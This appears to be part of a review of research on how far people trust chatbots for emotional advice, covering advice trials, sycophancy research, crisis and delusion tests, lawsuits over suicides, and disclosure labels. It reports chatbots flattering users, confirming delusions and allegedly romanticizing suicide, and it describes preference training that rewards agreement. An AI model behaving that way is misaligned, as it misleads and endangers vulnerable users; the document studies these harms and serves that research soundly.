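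Attachment to a chatbot can come with both benefits and drawbacks for the same person. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey of companion users in which stronger attachment was associated with greater wellbeing but a less clear sense of who they were. A participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study relied on a chatbot to talk through feelings and wished that nobody else had to do the same. Taking the chatbot away from someone in that position would not give them a friend to talk to.

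So far, there is stronger evidence against particular ways of creating and ending attachments than against attachment itself. Companies can remove guilt-inducing goodbyes without making a chatbot less comforting. They can also announce changes well in advance and let people keep the old version for a while, which reduced mourning in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. If the old version is unsafe, however, the users who most want to keep it may be the ones it is harming.

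## Do people trust a chatbot's emotional advice more than they should?

Most people who discuss a personal problem with a language model say they later follow its advice, even when a lot is at stake. This heavy reliance doesn't prove that they trust it too much, because nearly all the advice in the main trial was harmless. The stronger reason for concern is that people respond to warmth and agreement when they judge these systems, and those qualities are weak evidence that advice is sound. Training can make a model warmer and more agreeable without improving its advice.

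### The AI Security Institute's trial

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether people act on a model's advice and whether the advice helps them. Most of the team worked at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They recruited 2,302 adults, representative of the UK population, and had each talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies and interests.

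The researchers also varied the model's instructions. Some versions stressed safety, some asked for concrete steps, and some gave the model the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers.

Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants answered a second survey. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice. The model tended to make suggestions whatever the subject, and 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed its advice too. Of the three variations, only personal details made a reliable difference, raising the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

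The team later enlarged the trial and added two more models. ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the new results, which include the widely quoted figure of 79%:

| | November 2025 version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Followed personal advice | 75.6% | 75–79%, depending on the instructions |
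| Followed advice about hobbies | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Replies flagged as possibly harmful | 0.09% | 0.33% |

The advice had no measurable lasting benefit. In the first version, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse right after the conversation than those who had talked about hobbies. By the second survey, the groups no longer differed. People who had followed the advice felt better than people who hadn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. About 6% to 8% of people in every group had developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, so the averages don't seem to hide a group that the advice harmed.

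### Was it over-trust?

The trial can't measure over-trust directly, because participants got very little unsound advice. Software trained on the judgments of clinicians, career coaches and counselors checked every reply, and the model had to rewrite any that looked harmful. Following a suggestion to go for a walk at lunchtime isn't a mistake, even if the model knows nothing about the person.

Luettgau and colleagues are more worried that the stakes made little difference to whether people followed the advice. Separate software estimated how consequential each piece of advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, a rate not reliably different from that for low-stakes advice.

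People followed high-stakes advice as often as other advice, which is the trial's best evidence of poor calibration, though it isn't conclusive. If the high-stakes advice was as sound as the rest, they were right to do so. But they had no good way of knowing that it was, and most people would want better grounds for resigning from a job than for going for a walk. People were a little more cautious about the most serious problems, but 62% still followed the advice. Few conversations were about anything very grave, so the trial can't show what people do in a crisis.

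The researchers also relied on participants' own reports of whether they had followed the advice. Some participants may have given the answer they thought was expected, or counted one small step as following the advice. The trial had no group that got advice from a friend or a counselor, so it can't show whether people follow a model's advice more readily than a person's.

The lack of a lasting benefit doesn't show that the advice was bad, either. Everyone in the trial, including the control group, talked to a chatbot, and the researchers did not specifically select people in distress. A good career decision may also take longer than three weeks to make someone happier.

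### More trust, but the same decision

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison with human advice, though for a decision about money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a text chat with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. The researchers promised to pay out the prize as the winner had decided.

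People rated the model as much more trustworthy than the human advisers. The effect size was 0.92, which means that about 82% of those who talked to the model trusted it more than the average person trusted a human adviser, if ratings follow a bell curve. They also found it more rational and more convincing. Yet they gave about the same amount:

| | ChatGPT | Another participant |
|---|---|---|
| Words the adviser wrote | 525 | 65 |
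| Adviser affirmed what the person was doing | 87% | 47% |
| Adviser suggested an amount | 64% | 33% |
| Average amount suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 |

People who decided alone gave £30.40 on average. None of the differences in donations was statistically reliable, although the data are compatible with ChatGPT reducing donations by as much as £10.

The effect may be small partly because the model moved toward the view of the person it was advising, which left it little to change. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested giving less than £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers.

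These results are another reason to measure trust and reliance separately. A high rating may just mean that the adviser was fluent and agreeable. The human advisers were also easy to beat, since they were strangers who wrote only a few lines. Of the people they advised, 36% didn't believe they were talking to a human, but the main results held when the researchers left those people out.

Models can still change what people do. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that models can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. In the donation experiment, ChatGPT had no instructions to persuade anyone. In the advice trial, people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, so they weren't only doing what they had already planned.

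### Sounding empathic and being competent

Readers often rate a model's replies as more empathetic than a professional's. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues took 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on Reddit and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals who didn't know who had written each reply rated 45% of ChatGPT's as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. But the doctors were volunteers who wrote about 50 words per reply, while ChatGPT wrote about 200, and the raters weren't the patients who had asked the questions.

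Later studies compared chatbot and human replies to personal problems. In *When ELIZA Meets Therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025), cited by Amat-Lefort and colleagues, readers could hardly distinguish ChatGPT's replies from therapists' replies, and sometimes rated ChatGPT's as closer to the principles of good therapy. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared models' advice on wellbeing with the most popular advice on Reddit and ranked the models' advice higher for both warmth and effectiveness.

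These studies show that models write very good single replies. Therapy also requires finding out what keeps a particular person's problem going, choosing a technique that suits it, and changing course if the technique doesn't help. In a study reported in August 2026, researchers scored a chatbot's therapy sessions on the scale used for human therapists. The chatbot did well on empathy and poorly on adapting the techniques of cognitive behavioral therapy to the person.

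A user is likely to notice only one of these two qualities. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is dreading her sister's wedding because she has panic attacks. It answers kindly and teaches her a breathing exercise. A therapist might ask what she thinks will happen there, learn that she is afraid of fainting in front of people, and plan some smaller gatherings for her to practice on first. If she has never had therapy, she doesn't know to expect that question, and she could naturally conclude from the kind reply that the chatbot is good at helping people with panic attacks.

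Research on health advice suggests that this kind of mistake is common. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an experiment in which a chatbot called Aida gave 477 adults false health claims. A chatty, humanlike style made people more confident in the claims. Checking the facts protected participants, but only about half did. The Oxford Internet Institute reports a trial in which nearly 1,300 people worked through medical scenarios. Those who used language models had trouble telling good recommendations from poor ones.

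Emotional advice is even harder to check, because a person can look up the right dose of a painkiller but not whether to forgive their father.

The people who most need help may pay the least attention to accuracy. Volpato and colleagues cite a study of AI support for social anxiety in which people with more severe problems came to trust the AI because it seemed empathic and didn't judge them. People with milder symptoms trusted it less because it made mistakes, forgot earlier conversations and missed the details of their situation.

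### How training rewards agreement

Developers train language models to converse well partly by asking people to compare replies. A rater sees two answers to the same message and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second program to predict which replies people will like, then adjust the model so that this program scores its replies highly.

Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its replies works well for qualities a rater can see, such as clarity and kindness. But if a reply encourages someone to confront their brother, the rater never finds out whether the two are still speaking a month later. Training therefore improves how advice sounds more reliably than it improves what happens when people follow it.

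Training on human preferences also rewards sycophancy, because people like replies that agree with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed a set of human preferences used in training and found that raters tended to choose the reply that matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

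OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update within days. The company later said that a new training signal, based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, had probably weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard tests, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. A few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway.

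In this case, users' approval was part of the problem, so collecting more of the same feedback wouldn't have revealed the problem. Experts can have similar preferences. In *When AI Gives Advice*, they rated GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

Training a model only to be warmer can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, retrained five language models to write more warmly and then tested them on questions with known answers. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, depending on the task, and were more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad.

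The researchers also used the same method to train some models to be colder, and these did not lose accuracy as the warm ones did. So the warmth seems to have caused the errors, not the retraining. Warmth may have this effect because models learn from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind.

The experiment shows that users can't take a chatbot's warmth as a sign that its answers are accurate, and that the risk of error is greatest when a user is upset. But a warm model doesn't necessarily have to be inaccurate. The researchers rewarded warmth without also rewarding correct answers, and a developer could reward both.

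### What flattering advice does to people

The best-known evidence on how sycophancy affects users comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The team tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. According to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), the models tended to go along even when users described harmful or illegal behavior.

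In the team's experiments, people discussed interpersonal conflicts, including real ones from their own lives, with either a sycophantic model or a less sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

These experiments come closer to demonstrating over-trust than anything in the AI Security Institute's trial. A chatbot given only one side of a quarrel has little basis for judging who was right, yet people trusted it more when it told them they were right. But the experiments measured what people intended to do about a conflict, not what happened to the relationship afterwards.

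Maier and colleagues object to how the *Science* paper compares AI with people. Most of its human judgments came from Reddit, where users expect to argue, so an ordinary friend might agree more than the paper implies. To address this, they gave human and AI advisers the same task in a live chat. The model still affirmed people far more often, although the human advisers openly challenged the other person in only about 3% of conversations.

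Participants in that experiment noticed that the model's advice matched their initial opinion more closely than the human advisers' did, and they still trusted it more. People who saw more agreement also thought the adviser less manipulative, whether it was the model or a human. Agreement seems to reassure people when it ought to make them wonder whether the opinion is independent.

Flattery from a chatbot may also change what people expect from one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding.

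It is less clear that flattery makes people act on advice. In the AI Security Institute's trial, a model's overall sycophancy was not reliably linked to whether people followed its advice. People did follow advice more often after conversations with more flattery, but that result came from an unplanned analysis of particular kinds of sycophancy, so another trial needs to confirm it.

### Who trusts chatbots, and why

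The Oxford Internet Institute's *Large language models in the UK* reports that 31% of regular users turn to language models for personal and emotional support, and that 38% of the people surveyed trust them for relationship advice. Women were more likely than men to use them for support, and younger people used them more for everything.

Perceived privacy was the strongest predictor of trust among the three qualities that Amat-Lefort and colleagues linked to it, with a standardized coefficient of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for personalization and 0.15 for humanlikeness. The privacy coefficient may be too high, because answers about privacy and trust were so closely related that the questionnaire barely distinguished the two. People who thought the system was biased, for instance because it made assumptions about their culture or gender, trusted it slightly less.

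The reasons also differed between groups:

- Privacy mattered more to women's trust than to men's.
- Humanlikeness mattered most in the UK and the US. In Italy and Spain it had no reliable link with trust, while perceived bias did more damage there than elsewhere.
- For people over 45, humanlikeness made little difference to trust, though it did make the system seem more useful.

People without a college degree, like older users, used chatbots for their practical benefits whether or not they trusted them. Amat-Lefort and colleagues point out that people with the fewest alternatives may therefore use a chatbot for support without deciding whether it deserves their trust. People who saw themselves as worse off showed the same pattern, but it was too weak to pass a stricter statistical test. Someone who can't afford a therapist may have a low opinion of a chatbot and still find it better than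 nothing, so it would be a mistake to call these users gullible.

In the AI Security Institute's trial, the people most likely to follow the advice were younger, religious, or experienced with chatbots. Experience may not teach people what a model can't do, because those who have found chatbots useful are also the ones who keep using them, and much of what they learn may come from other tasks. A student who has good reason to trust ChatGPT with code, after seeing it fix a hundred of her errors, still has little reason to trust its advice about her boyfriend.

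Volpato and colleagues also studied how trust develops, using two-week diaries, interviews and 75 shared conversations. Participants trusted the AI more as it came to seem familiar, which happened when it tailored its replies to them. Their trust also depended on how they thought the AI worked and whether they felt they controlled the conversation.

The AI's language was personal, positive and persuasive with every user. This helped build trust, but it also seemed to make people less likely to remember that they were talking to a machine trained to converse like a person. Familiarity may therefore mislead people. Familiarity with a friend usually comes from years of seeing how their advice turns out, but a chatbot can produce the same feeling by repeating details the user typed in last week.

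### The limits users set

Many users trust chatbots with some problems but not others. The people Purohit and Heuer interviewed thought language models were inadequate for crises and trauma, but still used them for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness. Lee and See called this kind of selective trust "specificity".

People also seem to pay some attention to the quality of an argument. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the advice when the justification was bad. This is encouraging, but language models can almost always give a plausible justification, which can still be wrong.

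It is harder to know how well people keep to their limits. Purohit and Heuer's participants described their rules in interviews, rather than when they were tempted to break them. In the AI Security Institute's trial, most people with very serious problems still followed the model's advice.

People may also rely on chatbots more than they realize. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how often people ask a model to settle personal questions for them, such as whether to leave a job or a partner. Such requests became more common between 2023 and 2026 in two public collections of conversations. The researchers also analyzed 140,000 messages donated by 52 people. Many of the donors had not known how often they used AI this way and were unhappy to find out. Because they volunteered their data, they may have been unusually interested in their own habits, which would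 make their surprise stronger evidence that people don't notice how much they rely on chatbots.

Avoiding chatbots in a crisis reduces the risk of the worst outcomes, such as reinforced delusions or suicide, but it doesn't protect users from sycophancy, which researchers have found mostly in ordinary disagreements. A man who would never discuss suicidal thoughts with a chatbot may see no danger in describing last night's argument with his wife and asking who was being unreasonable.

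## How often does misplaced trust end in harm?

Nobody knows how often people come to harm because they trusted a chatbot too much. Families and journalists have described deaths and delusions that followed long conversations with chatbots, and tests show that some models still reply badly to people in crisis. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis. But to calculate a rate of harm, researchers would need to know how many people received unsafe replies, how many believed them, and how many ended up worse off than they would have been without the chatbot.

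### Tessa's dieting advice

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, and psychologists wrote its replies in advance. In a trial of 700 women at risk, those who used it became less worried about their weight and shape than those on a waitlist. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered it to the public.

In May 2023, as NEDA was preparing to close its telephone helpline, an activist named Sharon Maxwell tried Tessa and reported that it had advised her to cut calories and weigh herself regularly. This is common weight-loss advice, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline within days. Cass, the company that ran the software, had added a generative AI feature to answer questions, and NEDA said nobody had told it about the change.

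The trial had tested a fixed script, so its good results were weak evidence of how the altered product would perform. A visitor to NEDA's website had no way of knowing this. Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder, recognized the advice as harmful. Her case shows that the product gave an unsafe reply, but we don't know how many other people received similar advice or whether anyone followed it.

### Lawsuits over deaths

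In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, alleging that long, intimate conversations with the app's characters had led her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, to kill himself. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the parties have since settled. No trial will therefore decide whether she was right. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer.

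Most of the other lawsuits concern ChatGPT. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods when a trusted person might have encouraged him to get professional help. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and has said in court that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. ChatGPT could have done both over a long series of conversations.

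Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative.

In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, also sued. Police say her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a separate suit by Soelberg's estate to proceed alongside a similar case in state court, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT had fed the delusions.

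The number of lawsuits against OpenAI has grown quickly. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge grouped 13 of them at the end of January. By December 1 there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability.

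In one of the newest cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. He had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, and his father said, "We felt that our son is totally safe." His father alleges that after Mathias told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts, it acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticized death. Those conversations took place in March and April, after OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the allegations are no longer only about that model.

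Parents' trust is also at issue in lawsuits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. Lawmakers have also responded by creating new duties for companies whose chatbots talk to people in distress.

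### What can a single case prove?

The deaths are not in dispute, and the complaints quote conversations that the people had with the chatbots. The complaints' account of how those conversations affected them is still an allegation. Lawyers choose which passages to quote, and a reader of the complaint doesn't see the rest of the person's life.

Coincidence is also a real possibility when a product has so many users. The World Health Organization estimates that about 720,000 people a year die by suicide, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If they died by suicide at the world average rate, about 72,000 of them would die this way each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. So we can't blame ChatGPT for a death just because the person used it in their last weeks. The evidence has to come from what ChatGPT wrote and how the person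 responded.

There may also be more cases of harm than lawsuits, because many families never see the conversations and few people will sue over a lesser harm, such as a ruined friendship.

Doctors who treat a patient can consider other causes more thoroughly than lawyers do in a complaint. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, describes a patient whose delusions a chatbot had supported. The clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors that affected the patient's behavior, engagement with treatment and worsening mental state, but not the main cause of the psychosis. Some of the lawsuits may involve a similar mixture of causes, which would make it hard to give a yes-or-no answer about whether the chatbot caused the harm.

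### How do models reply to people in crisis?

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested models on invented cases. They first described people with various conditions and asked the models questions such as how willing they would be to work closely with each person. GPT-4o gave stigmatizing answers 38% of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, did so 75% of the time. The models showed more stigma toward alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than toward depression.

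The team then sent messages that suggested suicidal thoughts, delusions, mania and other symptoms. The models replied inappropriately about 20% of the time, while human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time. Publicly available therapy chatbots did worse than the general models. When a user claimed to be dead, a known delusion, models often failed to say that the user was alive.

*Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy* (Rolvien, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems with GPT-4o as a talking avatar. Two psychotherapists each acted out 12 scenarios about suicide or substance use, and two others rated the avatar's replies. Seven of the 24 conversations contained a reply that a rater considered critical, and three contained a highly critical one. The worst-rated replies were all about alcohol. When a user who claimed to be underage asked about getting alcohol for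 a birthday, the avatar suggested that the user's parents might buy it, or a sister if she was already 18.

The two therapists who had talked to the avatar, who averaged 12 years in the profession, reported that it had given them no risky or harmful information. Bad replies may be harder to notice during a conversation than when reading it afterwards. If so, we can't expect an upset user to notice them. But only four people took part, and the two raters gave the same score just 22% of the time, so some of the disagreement may reflect personal judgment.

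GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer models show signs of improvement. Rolvien and colleagues cite a review in which the even older GPT-3.5 flagged only 56.6% of explicit messages about self-harm. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 tests used different messages and standards, so their results can't be compared directly. Experts on the panel summarized in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* agreed that ChatGPT and Gemini are good at responding quickly to distress and pointing people to reliable help.

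A referral is also the easiest part of a chatbot's response to check. But someone in crisis may already know the helpline number and keep talking to the chatbot, in which case the rest of the conversation matters more than the referral.

### Do newer models go along with delusions?

A therapist who treats delusions tries to acknowledge the patient's fear without agreeing with the belief behind it. If a man believes his neighbors are sending him messages through the lights, the therapist might say that this sounds frightening and ask how he has been sleeping. Someone who says "Then you should answer them" is also being supportive, but makes the delusion worse.

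Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, tested whether six models could keep the two apart. They used 40 real cases to invent 30 people with delusions, such as believing that the AI was sentient or that they had received a spiritual revelation. Another language model played these people in 16-turn conversations, in which their distress grew until they mentioned harming themselves or others. Each person also had a second version with the same distress but no delusion.

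| Model | Turns in which it confirmed a delusion |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 | under 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 30B | 53–61% |

Without the delusion, every model stayed below 6%. The weaker models could recognize distress in both versions, but they were much less likely to suggest help when the distress was part of a delusion. For example, Llama 3.1 8B offered help to a user who disclosed self-harm, but when the user explained the same behavior through a delusion, it validated the behavior as meaningful.

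The failures were associated with a model gradually accepting the user's beliefs, not with how much it comforted the user. This is encouraging because it means a model doesn't have to be cold to be safe. Telling the models to assess the user's distress before replying did not reduce the problem, but they confirmed fewer delusions when they had to look for delusions specifically and plan how to respond. Even then, they suggested help less often to users with delusions than to users without them.

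GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better than we would expect from the earlier tests of GPT-4o, though the tests were too different for a direct comparison. The improvement doesn't protect everyone, because the other four models have downloadable weights, and a small company can build a companion app on one of them without any of the monitoring that OpenAI or Anthropic might add. Several of those four are also small or old, and we can't tell from the study how much of the gap between them and the other two is due to size or age.

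Subtle delusions may be a bigger problem than obvious ones. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) describe a test by Yeung and colleagues in which models were more likely to reinforce delusions that users only hinted at than ones they stated outright. People in the early stages of psychosis may well express themselves this way, and a good reply could help most at that stage.

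### What real conversations add

A simulated user can't become deluded, so these tests show only the chatbot's side of what happens. Jared Moore, who led the 2025 tests, has since worked with others to study chat logs from 19 people who experienced delusions involving chatbots, containing nearly 400,000 messages. According to Tech Policy Press, the researchers found signs that the person and the chatbot each contributed to the break from reality. Aquilina and colleagues note that the chatbots' messages were full of sycophancy.

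In a separate set of interviews with nine people who had been through such a spiral, more than half had first used chatbots for practical tasks and work. A warning aimed at people seeking emotional support would have missed them.

The logs average about 20,000 messages per person, compared with 16 turns in a simulated conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article by clinicians, argues that this difference matters and describes users who drift toward delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, often without a single tipping point. A model could pass a short test and still go along with a belief that gradually grows stranger.

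But the researchers chose these 19 people because something had gone wrong. To find out whether long conversations cause delusions, they would need to compare this group with people who talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well. Mania can make people talk more, so the huge number of messages may partly be a symptom.

### More than a million people a week

In October 2025 OpenAI published the first large-scale estimates of how many users show signs of serious trouble. The last column converts its percentages to numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

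| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

We can't add these rows together, because the same person may appear in more than one. We also can't multiply them by 52 to get a yearly total, because many of the same people probably come back each week.

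OpenAI used software to find these conversations, and Diel and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company has verified the results. Even a small error rate can badly distort a count of something rare. If the software wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users who had no suicidal intent, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms, or two-thirds of the 1.2 million. The software could also miss people who hide their plans or describe them indirectly. OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure.

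Even a perfect count of suicidal users would not measure harm. In national surveys, about 5% of American adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so a product with 800 million users would have many suicidal users even if it had no effect on them. We can't tell from the estimate how many became suicidal because of ChatGPT, how many received a bad reply, or what any of them did next.

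A later figure from Anthropic comes closer to measuring misplaced trust. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used software to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed an unfounded theory. This is a share of conversations, not people, so we can't compare it with OpenAI's percentages. It also measures only potential distortion, because the researchers generally couldn't see whether the user left with a false belief.

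### What the research leaves out

Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles, published up to 2026, on how chatbots based on language models might harm mental health. The articles describe many kinds of harm, including bad advice, dependence, reinforced delusions and failures in a crisis, but rarely measure how common or severe these harms are.

The evidence is thinnest for some of the most alarming harms. Six of the seven articles on delusions and psychosis were theoretical, and the seventh tested models on invented messages. Of the 29 studies on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to invented cases and only two examined patients' interactions with a chatbot. Testing replies alone doesn't show whether a person would follow a bad reply, argue with it or close the app.

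Some studies also suggest that poor mental health can lead to dependence on chatbots. One followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression.

Diel and colleagues deliberately left out articles about benefits, and they warn readers not to conclude that chatbots do more harm than good. They included articles that had not been peer reviewed, and they did not grade the quality of individual studies. Their review is a good guide to what might go wrong, but a health service can't use it to judge whether its patients would be better off without chatbots.

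For many users, the alternative to a chatbot is no help at all, which was Colby's argument for computer therapy in 1966. Reports of deaths also reach the public much more easily than reports of people who talked to a chatbot and survived. The 30 students who credited Replika with stopping their suicidal thoughts, for example, had no reason to file a lawsuit.

OpenAI's figures don't show whether ChatGPT helps more suicidal people than it harms. If it persuaded 1 in 100 of the 1.2 million people in the company's estimate to get help and pushed 1 in 1,000 closer to suicide, it would help 12,000 people and harm 1,200. The figures are also compatible with the opposite rates, under which it would harm 12,000 and help 1,200.

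To estimate how often misplaced trust ends in harm, researchers could follow users who agree to share both their conversations and their medical records, and compare what happens to people in similar distress before and after a company changes its model. This would avoid assigning suicidal people to an unsafe chatbot, which would be unethical. Companies would have to let outside researchers contact their users, and many users would have to trust the researchers with their most private conversations.

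## Do labels, reminders and disclaimers change how far people trust a chatbot?

Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program when she asked him to leave the room, and the people who mourned GPT-4o knew it was software. People can confide in a machine or grow attached to it without mistaking it for a person, so telling them it's a machine may not change much.

Four kinds of message are supposed to keep trust in check:

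- A label states where the words come from, such as "This reply was written by an AI."
- A reminder repeats the label during a conversation.
- A general disclaimer describes limits that apply to every answer, such as "I'm not a substitute for a professional."
- A statement of doubt concerns the answer just given, such as "I'm not sure these are panic attacks."

Labels make support feel less warm. General disclaimers tend to make people rely less on good and bad advice alike, though in one experiment a disclaimer helped people tell the two apart. A model can help people reject wrong answers by expressing doubt about particular answers, if it does so at the right moments. Almost all the evidence on reliance comes from quizzes and factual questions, so applying it to emotional conversations takes some guesswork.

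### The same reply, credited to a person or an AI

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who the recipient thought had written it. AI-generated messages made people feel more heard than human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people in Yin, Jia and Wakslak's experiment felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the labels were accurate, so the two effects seem to be about the same size.

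*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies to participants' emotional situations, but the researchers credited some of them to a human. Participants rated the replies credited to a human as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. If they suspected that the supposed human had used AI, they felt less supported.

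The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. This makes sense, because "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful" means less from something that may not be able to feel sorry, while a tip about sleep is equally useful whatever its source.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people read medical advice credited to a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. They rated advice credited to a human as more empathic than advice credited to an AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and more reliable by 0.28. With a gap of 0.27, about 61% of people who thought a human had written the advice would find it more empathic than the average person who thought an AI had. They rated advice credited to a human working with an AI no higher than advice credited to an AI alone.

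The advice was the same whatever the label, so this loss of trust is not calibration. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found the same problem with news. In its experiments with 4,976 people, the label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate.

The experiments also compare people who think they are hearing from a human with people who think they are hearing from an AI. Someone who opens ChatGPT already knows it is an AI, so a label gives them no new information. They may still prefer a human. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, reports that people tend to choose human empathy even when they have to wait for it or have rated the AI's replies as more empathic.

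### The Koko experiment

Labels matter more when AI writes on behalf of a person. Koko is an online service where people ask other users for emotional support. Gizmodo reports that in a test that became public in January 2023, helpers could have GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, draft a reply, which they could then edit, send or reject. Koko's co-founder Rob Morris said on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received support this way. He said they had rated the AI-composed messages significantly higher than messages people wrote on their own, according to Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023).

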